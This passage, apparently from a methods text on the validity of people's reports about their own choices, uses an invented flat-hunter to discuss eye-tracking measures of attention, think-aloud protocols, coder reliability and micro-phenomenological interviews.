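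People also rarely face the same moral choice twice. Judith may view dozens of flats but be overpaid by a landlord only once. With no pattern of past choices to recall, she is likely to cite a general rule, such as "I don't cheat people", that is more consistent than her behaviour. Researchers have no pattern to check the rule against either, unless they invent further cases.

Finally, people want to look good, to others and to themselves, so they tend to report principles that sound respectable rather than self-interest or influences they find hard to defend, such as physical contact. The same desire can distort their choices. In *Do we say what we do?*, some people read a "cheap talk" script, meant to reduce the gap between hypothetical and real answers, before making moral choices about health care. They were willing to pay less to save lives than those who hadn't read it. If Judith exaggerates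 her generosity both in hypothetical choices and in her account of them, her stated and fitted weights will agree, but neither will match what she does with real money.

### Getting the judgment before the principle

Asking for principles can also change the judgment. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people in three experiments who thought about their reasons were more likely to oppose harmful actions than people who relied on their intuitions. This is another reason to record what Judith did, or would do, before asking her why.

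The interviewer can then change one detail at a time, as Cushman and colleagues did. For example, the interviewer could ask whether Judith would have kept the money if the landlord had been a pensioner living on the rent, or if she'd had to sign a statement that the refund was correct. Her answers are still hypothetical, but they show which details matter to her without her having to name a principle. It is best to space these cases out and mix them with others, because seeing them together can change how she judges them.

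Once a principle emerges, the interviewer should ask Judith separately whether she recognises it as one she follows and whether she approves of it. She may agree that she treats keeping quiet as less serious than lying, yet be ashamed of it. If the interviewer writes down only the principles she approves of, the record will omit one that may well determine what she does the next time someone overpays her.

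## Comparing reports with eye movements

When Judith says how much light counted, a researcher can compare her answer with her choices, but her choices don't show which facts she read before she made them. If she chooses on a screen, an eye tracker can record that. Some economists have used eye trackers to study attribute non-attendance, which means ignoring an attribute when choosing. They can ask people which attributes they ignored, check which attributes people barely looked at, or infer from people's choices that an attribute made no difference. The three methods often give different answers for the same person.

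### What an eye tracker records

People see fine detail only with the centre of the retina, which takes in about 2% of the visual field, so Judith has to move her eyes to read first the rent and then the travel time. As Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013) explain in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, the eyes move in jumps called saccades, which can take as little as 20 to 40 milliseconds. People take in little during a saccade. Between saccades, the eyes stay almost still in pauses called fixations, which usually last 200 to 500 milliseconds.

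The researcher marks off the part of the screen that shows each attribute. Software then counts the fixations on each part, adds up their durations to get the dwell time, and lists the order in which Judith looked at the parts. If each flat has its own column, looking down a column suggests that she is judging one flat as a whole, and looking across a row suggests that she is comparing flats on a single attribute.

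All of these measures depend on the researcher's decisions. In *An Exploratory Application of Eye-Tracking Methods in a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Vass, Rigby and colleagues (2018) counted a pause as a fixation if it lasted at least 75 milliseconds. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017) required at least 80. Researchers also have no agreed rule for how much space to mark off around a word or logo, and a larger area collects more fixations.

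### How many looks count as attention?

Dwell time is continuous, but a person either ignored an attribute or didn't, so the researcher needs a cut-off. Balcombe and colleagues required at least two fixations on an attribute, because a person has to look at two values to compare them. They classed a person as having ignored the attribute throughout if she fell short of this in more than half of her choices.

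Suppose Judith makes eight choices between two flats, and the eye tracker records these looks at the travel times.

| Choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dwell time (milliseconds) | 700 | 250 | 0 | 150 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 0 |

If one fixation is enough to count as attention, she attended to the commute in six of the eight choices. If she needs two, she attended to it in only two choices, and the researcher classes her as having ignored it. With a cut-off of 200 milliseconds of dwell time, she attended to it in exactly half of her choices, just enough to avoid being classed that way. If she says "I ignored the commute", she is wrong by the first and third rules and right by the second, though her eye movements are the same in each case.

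Van Loo and colleagues found that the cut-off matters just as much with real data. They recorded the gaze of 81 American coffee buyers, who each made eight choices between two packets of coffee, with the option of choosing neither. The packets differed in price and in whether they carried each of four labels, such as Fair Trade and USDA Organic. With a cut-off of one fixation, between 12% and 23% of the buyers counted as ignoring a label, depending on the label. With a cut-off of two, the range was 41% to 56%.

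### People who said they ignored something

Balcombe and colleagues asked 40 students to make 12 choices between three baskets of food. Each basket had a price and a traffic-light label that showed in green, amber or red how much salt, sugar, fat and saturated fat it contained. Afterwards the students said which attributes they had ignored.

Students' answers about which attributes they had ignored had little to do with where they had looked. Those who said they had ignored an attribute did not fixate on it significantly less often than other students did. They gave a smaller share of their fixations to two of the five attributes, saturated fat and price, but the difference was small, and for price it was only borderline significant. Four students gave sugar a larger share of their fixations than average and then said they had ignored it. One student did not look at a price in any of the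 12 choices, yet named price as one of only two attributes they had attended to.

People may know where they look even when their reports don't match their eye movements. They were asked what they ignored, and someone can read a sugar label in every choice without letting it affect any of them. People also can't be expected to keep count. In the study by Vass and colleagues, women made about 48 eye movements in each choice, or more than 500 over the whole task, so any answer at the end is a summary. These explanations fit less well for the student who never looked at a price. However, Balcombe and colleagues suggest that people sometimes infer one attribute from the others, for instance by assuming that a healthier basket costs more. Such a student could sincerely say that price had mattered after only guessing it.

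The students' answers did contain information about their choices. Balcombe and colleagues built a model that let an attribute have less weight for students who said they had ignored it and, separately, for students who had barely looked at it. An attribute that students said they had ignored still had about 65% of the weight it had for the others. For students who had barely looked at it, the figure was 38%, though that estimate rests on only six people. The model fitted best when it used both the students' answers and their eye movements, and much worse when the researchers assumed that attributes people said they had ignored had no weight.

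Balcombe and colleagues conclude that people say "I ignored it" to mean that something mattered little. That is plausible, because a person who can answer only yes or no cannot say "hardly". But the 65% is an average, and it would be about the same if a third of these students had truly ignored the attribute and the rest had weighed it like everyone else. Interviewers can avoid some of this confusion by letting people answer "a little".

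Vass and colleagues found a closer match. They asked 40 women to make 11 choices, each among two invented breast-screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in the chance of detecting a cancer, the risk of unnecessary follow-up and the cost to the woman. Afterwards, the women said which of these they had ignored.

| Attribute | Dwell time per choice, women who said they attended to it | Dwell time per choice, women who said they ignored it |
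|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a cancer | 1.97 seconds | 1.13 seconds |
| Risk of unnecessary follow-up | 2.01 seconds | 1.44 seconds |
| Cost | 0.88 seconds | 0.81 seconds |

Women who said they had ignored the chance of detection or the risk of follow-up looked at it for significantly less time. But on average they still spent more than a second on it per choice, which is long enough to read a percentage several times, so most of them can't have meant that they skipped it.

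For cost, the difference was tiny and not significant, and Vass and colleagues suggest that people's reports of ignoring cost may be unreliable, but their data are not enough to tell. The standard error of the difference was 0.34 seconds, so even if women who ignored cost had looked at it for 40% less time, as with detection, the study would probably have missed the difference. Cost is also quick to read, so a woman who glanced at "£250" would have looked at it for under a second whether she then weighed it or dismissed it. Cost had no detectable effect on the women's choices overall, as one might expect in Britain, where screening is free. The women who said they ignored it may therefore well have been right.

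### Does gaze do better than the report?

When stated and visual non-attendance disagree, the eye-tracking measure is not necessarily the more accurate one. Van Loo and colleagues tested whether attributes that people had barely looked at still affected their choices. They did not ask the buyers what they had ignored, so the study compared gaze only with choices.

When buyers had barely looked at the Fair Trade label, it had no detectable effect on their choices. But price affected the choices even of buyers classified as having ignored it, under all six classification rules the researchers tried. The same was true of the organic label under five of the six. Giving no weight to attributes buyers had barely looked at made the model fit worse than assuming that everyone had considered every attribute.

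Van Loo and colleagues think buyers knew the organic logo and the usual form of a price well enough to take them in at a glance, or even from the corner of an eye. The logos were large and close together, and the packets carried little else. Van Loo and colleagues also admit that the eye tracker may have missed some looks.

They then compared gaze with a statistical method that infers from each person's choices which attributes she ignored. Gaze, with a cut-off of two fixations, classed 33 of the 81 buyers as ignoring Fair Trade. The statistical method classed 15 that way, and only eight buyers were in both groups. The statistical method has an arbitrary cut-off too, so the comparison doesn't show which was right. But a researcher who used either one to correct buyers' reports could easily replace a true report with a false one.

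### How looking is related to choosing

Gaze is related to choice, though, and the best-known account of how is the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel applied to simple choices in 2010. In this model, a person choosing between two options gathers evidence moment by moment until the balance in favour of one is large enough. While she looks at one option, the value of the other counts for less. Leaving out random noise and a constant that sets the speed, the balance in favour of option A changes at these rates:

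while looking at A: value of A − θ × value of B

while looking at B: θ × value of A − value of B

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 1, gaze makes no difference, and the smaller it is, the more gaze matters.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and Judith values both flats at 5. While she looks at the bright flat, the balance moves towards it by 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 points a second, and while she looks at the dark one it moves back just as fast. If she spends three seconds on the bright flat and two on the dark one, the bright flat ends up 2.5 points ahead, even though she likes them equally. Now suppose she values the bright flat at 7 and the dark one at 4. Looking at the bright flat adds 5 points a second to its lead, and looking at the dark one takes away only 0.5. Even if she looks at the dark flat for three seconds and the bright one for two, the bright flat ends up 8.5 points ahead. So in this model,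 where she happens to look can decide her choice when she values the flats about equally, but seldom when she clearly prefers one.

Experiments have repeatedly found that people tend to choose the option they looked at longer, and that their last look usually falls on it. This may be partly because people look longer at what they already prefer. The review *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes a 2003 experiment in which Shimojo and colleagues made people turn their eyes towards one of two faces more often. This shifted preferences towards that face by about 10%. Showing one face for longer without making people move their eyes had no such effect. Shimojo and colleagues argued that people look more at what they like and come to like it more as they look.

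*Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether timing a prompt to people's eye movements could change their answers to moral questions. In an example given by UC Merced, where one of the researchers works, participants considered whether murder is sometimes justifiable and saw two possible answers. A computer picked one answer at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for long enough, the computer prompted them to decide immediately. Participants didn't know that their gaze had triggered the prompt, and they chose the target more often than chance.

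In 2018, Newell and Le Pelley reported an adjusted version of the experiment that found the effect for some perceptual judgments but not for moral ones. They suggested that the original result came from how the researchers analysed it. If a participant had not looked at the answers for long enough within three seconds, no prompt came and the researchers left the trial out. According to *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, this happened in 16% of trials, and in many of these the participant had looked only at the answer she already preferred.

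A made-up extreme case shows why leaving out these trials could matter. Suppose that participants have firm opinions and always choose their own answer, which is the target in 50 of 100 trials. In those 50 trials, they always look at the target long enough to trigger the prompt, but in 16 of the others they don't. If those 16 are left out, participants will have chosen the target in 50 of the remaining 84 trials, or about 60%. Gaze timing would then seem to influence moral choices even though it had no effect on them.

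Even if the original effect is real, it needn't worry someone collecting statements of firmly held values, because the interruption should affect people with firm opinions least. It is a more serious worry for close choices. Judith may say she chose a home for its light when she did so only because she happened to be looking at the photograph of the bay window as the agent asked for an answer, and she would have no way of knowing.

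### Why looking longer doesn't mean caring more

The drift-diffusion model, as described here, is about looking at options, so it doesn't imply that a person who looks longer at the rent than at the light gives more weight to rent. Balcombe and colleagues tested whether looking at an attribute went with valuing it and found no good evidence that it did. Over the 12 choices, students fixated on sugar 85 times on average and on saturated fat 46 times, yet a model that gave the four nutrients equal average weight fitted best. Students cared much more about avoiding a red light than about getting a green one, but they looked at reds no more than at greens, allowing for how often each appeared. Students who spent longer on a choice were no more consistent.

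Layout explains some of what people look at. Van Loo and colleagues changed the order of the logos from one choice to the next so that position wouldn't favour any of them. Vass and colleagues showed half of the women the risks as percentages only, and the other half percentages with a grid of small icons. The icons didn't significantly change how long the women looked at each attribute, but 49% of eye movements were vertical with icons, compared with 44% without. A researcher who treats vertical movements as a sign that someone judges each option as a whole would take this effect of the graphics for a slight difference in how the women decided.

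People also need more time for information that is hard to read. The women in the screening study looked at the two risks almost twice as often as at the cost. Vass and colleagues suggest that the risks either mattered more to the women or were harder to understand, and we can't tell which from dwell time alone. Judith could look at a confusing energy rating for ten seconds without it affecting her choice, then rule the flat out after half a second's look at a familiar rent.

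She can also think about something without looking at it. She can, for example, remember the travel time from the first listing while her eyes rest on the second. *How Information Availability Interacts with Visual Attention during Judgment and Decision Tasks* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) describes research in which people recalling an arrangement of objects moved their eyes over a blank screen roughly as they had when the objects were there. An eye tracker would record those looks, but nothing on the screen would show what the person was thinking about.

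Looking can serve other purposes too. At a flat viewing, for example, Judith may be looking for a place to plug in her kettle. Pärnamets and colleagues point out that someone may look at an item again because she has forgotten it or didn't take it in the first time, although researchers have treated second looks as a sign of comparing options. They also cite a field study by Gidlöf and colleagues in which shoppers' gaze was much the same over their whole time at the shelf whether they were choosing a product or just searching for one.

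### What an eye tracker can check

Eye movements are most useful as evidence against a person's claim to have read or compared something, such as the travel times of every pair of flats. They work best for this when the values are new to the person, change from one choice to the next and appear well apart on the screen, so that the person can't know them without looking at them.

The researcher should set the cut-off before seeing the data, then check whether another reasonable cut-off changes the conclusion. If it does, as with Judith's eight choices, we can't tell from the gaze data whether her report is true. The researcher should also match each question to the right record. "Did you read the travel times?" is about looking, so the eye tracker can help to answer it, while "Did they make any difference?" is better compared with her choices.

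If researchers ask after every choice, the person still remembers it, but Balcombe and colleagues worried that repeated questions might lead people to ignore attributes. Van Loo and colleagues add that such questions reveal what the researcher is interested in. The eye tracker may also affect attention. Vass and colleagues had the women keep their heads on a rest in a dark room, and suspected that this could remind them that someone was recording their gaze and make them attend more closely than usual. Researchers can also replay a person's gaze to her as a memory aid, but then her account is no longer independent of the record.

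Most value statements can't be checked against eye movements. Judith's card is about how she chooses homes in general, and she chose most of hers when nobody was recording her eyes. A researcher could give her eye-tracking glasses for her next viewing, but they wouldn't show why she looked at something. The card mentions corners where a visitor would want to sit and read, and if she looks at a corner for four seconds, she may be imagining an armchair there or checking for damp.

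An eye tracker is better suited to checking whether she reads the rent, the lease length or the deposit, because these are printed in one place. But such details are mostly just useful for making the choice, so Klingefjord and colleagues would keep them off a values card. They would instead include things like the intimacy a restaurant allows, which aren't printed anywhere.

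## Having people think aloud while they choose

An eye tracker can show that Judith read the rent, but not what she thought about it. To find out, a researcher can ask her to say her thoughts aloud as she compares the flats. This is called a concurrent report, and a report she gives afterwards is called retrospective. The best-known defence of thinking aloud as a method is Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which was partly a reply to Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about introspection.

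### Why the timing and the question matter

Ericsson and Simon argued that a psychologist who records what people say needs a theory of how they come to say it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs a theory of the balance. Their theory relies on the difference between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items, which she can lose within seconds if she turns to something else. Storing a new item in long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds, so Judith never stores much of what she thinks about the flats.

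A person who speaks while choosing can say what is in her short-term memory. Just after choosing, she still has some of it there, which helps her recall the rest. A month later, she remembers only fragments. On this theory, people give wrong reports because researchers ask too late, or ask about things people never attended to.

Ericsson and Simon thought that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had these flaws. Researchers had told some people that they took more electric shock than average and asked them why, a question anyone could answer by guessing. They had asked readers of the Updike scene how it would have affected them without one of its passages, but the readers could not remember a reaction they had never had. Researchers had also asked most of the questions too late for people to answer from short-term memory.

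Ericsson and Simon offer a different explanation of a 1931 experiment by Maier that sceptics often cite. Participants had to solve a puzzle by making a pendulum, and the experimenter gave them a hint. Those who said the solution came to them in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the hint led some people to the solution so directly that they lost the hint from short-term memory before they could report it.

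This reply explains why Nisbett and Wilson's participants were wrong, but doesn't show that they could have been right. Ericsson and Simon admitted they could only speculate about what those participants had attended to, because the studies hadn't recorded it.

### Three levels of speaking one's thoughts

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation, according to how much extra thinking a person has to do in order to speak.

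At Level 1, Judith voices a thought that is already in words. She reads the second listing, works out the difference in her head and says, "Eleven hundred, that's a hundred and fifty more."

At Level 2, Judith puts into words something that was in her mind in another form, such as a picture or a sound, without adding to it. For example, she imagines the living room in the morning and says, "Sun on the table, nearly up to the wall."

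At Level 3, Judith has to do some thinking she would not otherwise have done. If the researcher asks for her reasons, she may say, "I keep going back to this one because light matters more to me than the journey." Asking her to mention only her thoughts about light is also a Level 3 request, because she has to check whether each thought is about light.

Ericsson and Simon predicted that speaking at Level 1 would leave a person's thinking unchanged and that speaking at Level 2 would only slow it down. Speaking at Level 3 could change what she thinks and perhaps what she chooses, an effect researchers call reactivity. In an unpublished 1975 study, Baranowski had psychologists make two series of clinical judgments. During the second series, some of them spoke aloud, and he asked them questions whenever a judgment needed more explanation. For these psychologists, a model fitted to one series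 predicted the other less well than it did for colleagues who worked silently both times. Having to explain their judgments had apparently changed the weights they used.

We can't tell the level from the sentence alone. If Judith thinks "no, too dark for the plants" without anyone asking for a reason, she is speaking at Level 1 when she says it.

### Running a session

The researcher should give Judith a realistic task, such as choosing between listings she might actually rent, and ask her to say everything that goes through her mind. The University of Edinburgh's *Think aloud design kit*, which includes a script for testing a website, tells participants to keep talking as if they were alone, without planning or explaining what they say. Small changes in wording matter, and *Think alouds*, notes on a 1994 handbook, warns that "tell me what you think" sounds like a request for an opinion.

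Judith should then practise, because people are used to explaining themselves to whoever is listening. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend simple warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone thinking aloud says things like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty", which are steps in the calculation rather than explanations of it. If Judith says "first I multiply by the four, because that's easier", she is explaining and needs more practice. The handbook allows between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour for practice on a task similar to the real one but easier, which for Judith could be choosing between two lamps.

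Once Judith starts choosing between the flats, the researcher should say nothing except "keep on talking" when she falls silent. Even that prompt has a drawback, and Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, prefer thorough practice to frequent prompting. Asking Judith what she is thinking can influence the rest of her choice, and it also weakens the evidence. If she mentions the light unprompted, that is good evidence that she thought about it. It is weaker evidence if she mentions it when the researcher asks which features she considered, because the question tells her what sort of answer to give. If she says yes to "Did you think about the light?", she may not be remembering anything.

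The researcher then transcribes the recording and splits it into statements, each expressing one thought. It is best to write the list of codes before reading the transcript, by working out the different ways in which someone could choose between these flats. Part of Judith's transcript might look like this:

| Statement | Attribute | Kind of thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Eleven hundred." | Rent | Reading |
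| "That's a hundred and fifty more." | Rent | Comparing |
| "Forty minutes, hm." | Commute | Reading |
| "Sun on the table, lovely." | Light | Judging |
| "Where would the bookcase go?" | Other | Planning |
| "No, not that wall again." | Light | Judging |

Rent and light come up equally often in the transcript, but this doesn't mean they counted equally, any more than equal dwell times would. The transcript is more useful for showing what Judith did with each fact. She compared the rents but said nothing to suggest that the difference put her off, whereas she rejected a flat when she looked at the wall.

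A second person should code at least some of the same statements, without knowing which flat Judith took. Simple percentages make agreement between coders look better than it is, because two people will sometimes agree by chance. Researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

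Suppose two coders decide whether each of 50 statements is about light. Each says yes to 30 of them, and they agree on 40, or 80%. Two people who said yes at random 60% of the time would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of statements. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58, so the coders still disagree considerably about what Judith was thinking. Russo and colleagues had one judge code 448 transcripts and another check a tenth of them. Reliability was 0.93 for addition but 0.76 for choosing between gambles, the lowest of the four tasks.

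Coding takes so long that think-aloud studies are usually small. A language model could code many more transcripts, but researchers should check it as they would a human coder. They should compare its codes with a person's and hide the final choice from it. They could also test whether the codes predict each person's choice of flat better than the listings alone do. For that test, they would first have to cut the end of each transcript, where people tend to announce their choice.

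### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Some early experiments supported Ericsson and Simon. In one, by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart and 20 others worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, though the people who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

Russo and colleagues put the theory to a harder test. They gave 24 students four tasks: adding three-digit numbers mentally, solving anagrams, choosing between two gambles, and completing visual patterns from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. Each student did one task silently, one while thinking aloud, and the other two silently with a report after each problem.

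Thinking aloud made students slower at every task, by between 7% and 44%. It lowered their accuracy at addition by 14 percentage points and raised their accuracy with the gambles by 20 points. Accuracy did not change significantly in the other two tasks. Ericsson and Simon's theory could account for the drop in addition, because the sums already filled short-term memory, but it gave no reason to expect a change with the gambles. Under the theory, thinking aloud could also have affected performance on Raven's matrices, because people have to put pictures into words, but accuracy there did not change significantly.

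The result for gambles is the most relevant to choices like Judith's, although these gambles had a right answer, the one with the higher expected payoff. For example, a 32% chance of $6.90 is worth $2.21 on average, and a 54% chance of $4.30 is worth $2.32. Russo and colleagues speculate that students multiplied more carefully when they knew that someone would hear their mistakes. If so, Judith may pay more attention than usual to the lease and the energy rating when a researcher is listening, because she wants to seem like a sensible tenant.

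These results are uncertain, partly because each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so a few careful or careless ones could have made a large difference. All the students had also practised every method in an opening session, including one that asked them to explain why they had looked where they did. That is a Level 3 request, and Russo and colleagues could not rule out that it had affected how students thought aloud later.

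*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently. All these ways of reporting thoughts tended to make people slower.

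This is strong evidence that thinking aloud has little effect on performance on average. But an average can hide large effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy when they combined their four tasks, despite the changes in addition and gambles. Fox and Charness (2010) reported an exception in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, where thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's matrices.

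A choice of flat also has no correct answer, so thinking aloud should be judged by whether Judith still takes the same flat and considers the same things, not by her performance. Russo and colleagues describe a consumer study by Biehal and Chakravarti, also from 1989, in which thinking aloud did not change which products people chose but led them to organise their choices more around attributes and less around brands. Judith might likewise compare the two rents and then the two journeys, when in silence she would have imagined living in one flat and then in the other. She could still choose the same flat, but the transcript would misrepresent how she usually chooses.

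Russo and colleagues recommend always including a silent group for comparison. With only one person, the researcher could have her make some choices silently and others aloud, then check whether the fitted weights differ.

### Reporting afterwards, with a replay of one's gaze

Speaking during a choice might change it, so a researcher can ask for the report afterward instead. Russo and colleagues tried three versions of this, each with the report straight after each problem. Some students saw only their own answer, some saw the problem again, and some saw the problem with a replay of their eye movements on top of it. The table shows the average number of statements per problem.

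| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, own answer only | Afterwards, problem shown | Afterwards, gaze replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Anagrams | 13 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Gambles | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Raven's matrices | 18 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Students who saw only their answer made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than those who thought aloud, although they had finished the problem only moments before. Students who saw an addition problem again reported more steps than those who had thought aloud while adding. Russo and colleagues describe this difference as a fall, but their averages show a rise of about a third. These students were probably doing the sum again and describing that attempt.

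This complicates Newell and Shanks' advice to give people the same cues they had when choosing. With both listings in front of her, Judith may remember more, or she may choose again and report that choice as if it were the first. We can't tell from the numbers how much students forgot or made up, because the comparison is with what they said while thinking aloud, and thinking aloud may have changed what they did.

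The gaze replay produced the longest retrospective reports in three of the four tasks. But Russo and colleagues asked the students who saw the replay to explain why they looked where they did, which they acknowledge was improper because it invites people to theorise about themselves. With gambles, these students made more statements about strategy than those who thought aloud. They may have remembered their strategies or inferred strategies that fit the replay.

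A better question is "What was going through your mind here?" The researcher could also occasionally show a person someone else's eye movements, to check how much the person's account depends on the replay. If the person explains those just as readily, the replay is prompting explanations that don't come from memory.

### Analysing reasons before choosing

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) gives the clearest warning against asking for reasons too early. Wilson and Schooler compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who had not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons first and those who evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students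 who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may settle on poor criteria and choose by them, while people who evaluate every attribute come to see the options as more alike. A researcher who has Judith rate nine attributes before she chooses may therefore weaken her preferences, even without asking her to justify them.

Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of a good preference. Experts may know which courses are well taught, but a student who likes a jam the experts dislike has made no mistake. Wilson and colleagues conceded in 1993 that people's attitudes might be better informed after thinking about reasons, but argued that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. Someone collecting a report need not settle this, because if the questions changed what Judith prefers, her answers no longer describe the preference she arrived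 with.

### How far the defence reaches

Ericsson and Simon defended reports of thoughts that a person has attended to and can put into words, but they did not claim that people can report influences they never thought about. According to their theory, recognising something familiar can take as little as a tenth of a second and leaves only the result in short-term memory. When Judith walks into the bright flat, she may say "oh, I like this", but whatever produced that feeling may not have been a thought.

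People also leave out some of their thoughts. They tend to stop talking when a problem becomes difficult, and chess grandmasters often don't mention the information that leads them straight to a move. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a think-aloud record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". So the commute may have affected Judith's choice even if she never mentions it.

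Hurlburt objects more broadly that speech can't keep up with experience because it comes one word at a time. The people he interrupted with a beep often described several things happening at once, such as an image together with words, and some needed half an hour to describe one second. He is probably right that thinking aloud misses much of what experience is like. But someone who spends half an hour describing one second also has plenty of time to add things that weren't there, and a researcher who wants to know whether Judith considered the rent doesn't need that much detail.

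The evidence comes mostly from puzzles and other tasks that can be scored. Ericsson and Simon rely on this, arguing that when everyone agrees on what counts as doing a task well, the task limits how people can sensibly think about it. People don't agree on what makes a good choice of home, let alone a good decision about whether to leave a job or look after a parent.

Ericsson and Simon also point out that saying every thought aloud would change almost any social situation. A doctor who named each possible diagnosis would frighten the patient, and Judith would weaken her bargaining position if she said "I'd pay more for this" in front of the agent. Their solution is to recreate the task in private, as the psychologist Adriaan de Groot did when he showed chess players positions from unfamiliar games and had them think aloud without an opponent. Judith could similarly record herself thinking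 aloud at home as she goes through the week's listings.

The recording would capture how Judith narrows down the listings, but not what happens at the viewing, on the bus home or when she talks to her sister the next day. People make many of their most important choices in stages over weeks and with other people, and nobody knows in advance which moment to record. Researchers usually ask about such a choice after it has been made, when the person can only describe it from memory.

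## Interviewing people about one remembered choice

A researcher who interviews Judith after she has signed the lease can ask what she looks for in a flat, or what happened at the viewing on Tuesday. She can answer the first question without remembering any particular viewing, but to answer the second she has to remember Tuesday's viewing or make something up.

### Tuesday's viewing or viewings in general

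Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of particular events, from semantic memory, general knowledge not tied to any occasion. Judith knows that she likes daylight in much the same way as she knows that Paris is in France. When a researcher asks what she usually does, she can answer from this general knowledge, which includes what her sister says about her and the sort of person she would like to be. Her answer may be right, but it is also the kind of theory Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain themselves.

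A question about Tuesday should make her rely more on episodic memory, because she has to recall events that happened in one place and in some order. Those memories may not fit her theory of how she chooses. If she spent most of the visit worrying about the boiler, she may notice this when she describes Tuesday, but not when she says "I always go for light".

However, Judith can also answer the question without remembering the viewing, by working out what she must have done from what she usually does. "I looked at the windows first" sounds the same either way. One viewing may also be unusual, so a researcher who wants to know how she chooses flats in general should ask about several.

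### How a micro-phenomenological interview works

In the micro-phenomenological interview, which Pierre Vermersch developed as the "explicitation interview", the interviewer brings a person back to one specific moment and asks how it unfolded, but not why. Its supporters believe that people do a great deal in their minds without noticing, and can notice some of it afterwards with help. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a woman getting dressed, who may know that she chose her shoes for comfort, but not that she imagined how her feet would feel in the new pair after an hour's walk.

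The interviewer first helps Judith choose a single moment. Tuesday's viewing lasted twenty minutes, which is too long, but the moment when she knew she wanted the flat may have lasted a few seconds. Whenever she starts talking about flats in general or explaining herself, the interviewer brings her back to that moment.

The interviewer then asks what she could see, hear and feel. People often begin by saying that they remember nothing. Petitmengin and colleagues think we store much of what happens to us without trying, and that a sensation can bring it back. They suggest that to recall your first thought this morning, you would probably have to return in your mind to your bed.

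Once Judith is back in the room, the interviewer slows her down by asking what happened first and what happened next, then divides each step into smaller ones. If she says she looked at the window, the interviewer asks what she looked at first, and whether she saw only the window or the whole room as well. The questions point to a moment without suggesting what was in it. The interviewer goes back to the same moment several times, asking for more detail each time.

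According to *Toward a phenomenology of taking care*, "why" questions tend to bring out comments and opinions, so the interviewer never asks them. The question "How did you know that you had made your choice?" directs Judith to what happened when she decided, without asking her to justify anything.

Meanwhile, the interviewer watches for signs that Judith is recalling the moment. She says "I" and uses concrete words for places and things. She speaks more slowly, with silences and gestures, and looks into empty space instead of at the interviewer. She may switch to the present tense, though people also use it for habits, as in "I usually check the taps". If the signs disappear, the interviewer asks Judith something she can answer only by returning to the memory, such as where the agent was standing. These signs can't show that a memory is accurate, because someone who is vividly imagining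 a room might also speak slowly and stare into space.

The table shows part of an invented interview beside a leading version.

| Open question | Judith's answer | Leading question | Judith's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're back in the bedroom. Where are you?" | "In the doorway, with my coat on." | "So you walked in and noticed the light?" | "Yes, it was lovely." |
| "What do you see or hear?" | "The agent's on the phone. There's a stripe of sun on the floor." | "How did the sun make you feel?" | "Happy, I suppose." |
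| "What happens next?" | "I look at the long wall and try the bookcase against it." | "Was that when you decided?" | "It must have been." |
| "And then?" | "I'm working out where the bed goes. I've stopped looking round." | "Why does light matter so much to you?" | "I grew up in a basement." |
| "What happened just before that?" | "I don't know." | "So light was the main thing?" | "Definitely." |

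In the leading version, the interviewer brings up the light, the feeling and the decision, and Judith agrees. "It must have been" shows that she is working out an answer rather than remembering one. In the open version, she mentions both the sun and the bookcase herself, and the interviewer doesn't press her when she says she doesn't know.

### Interviews after swapped photographs

Petitmengin and colleagues tested the interview using Johansson and colleagues' card trick, which gives people the photograph they rejected. Thirty management and engineering students each chose between two faces 15 times, taking as long as they liked. The experimenter asked about six of these choices and swapped the photograph in three of them.

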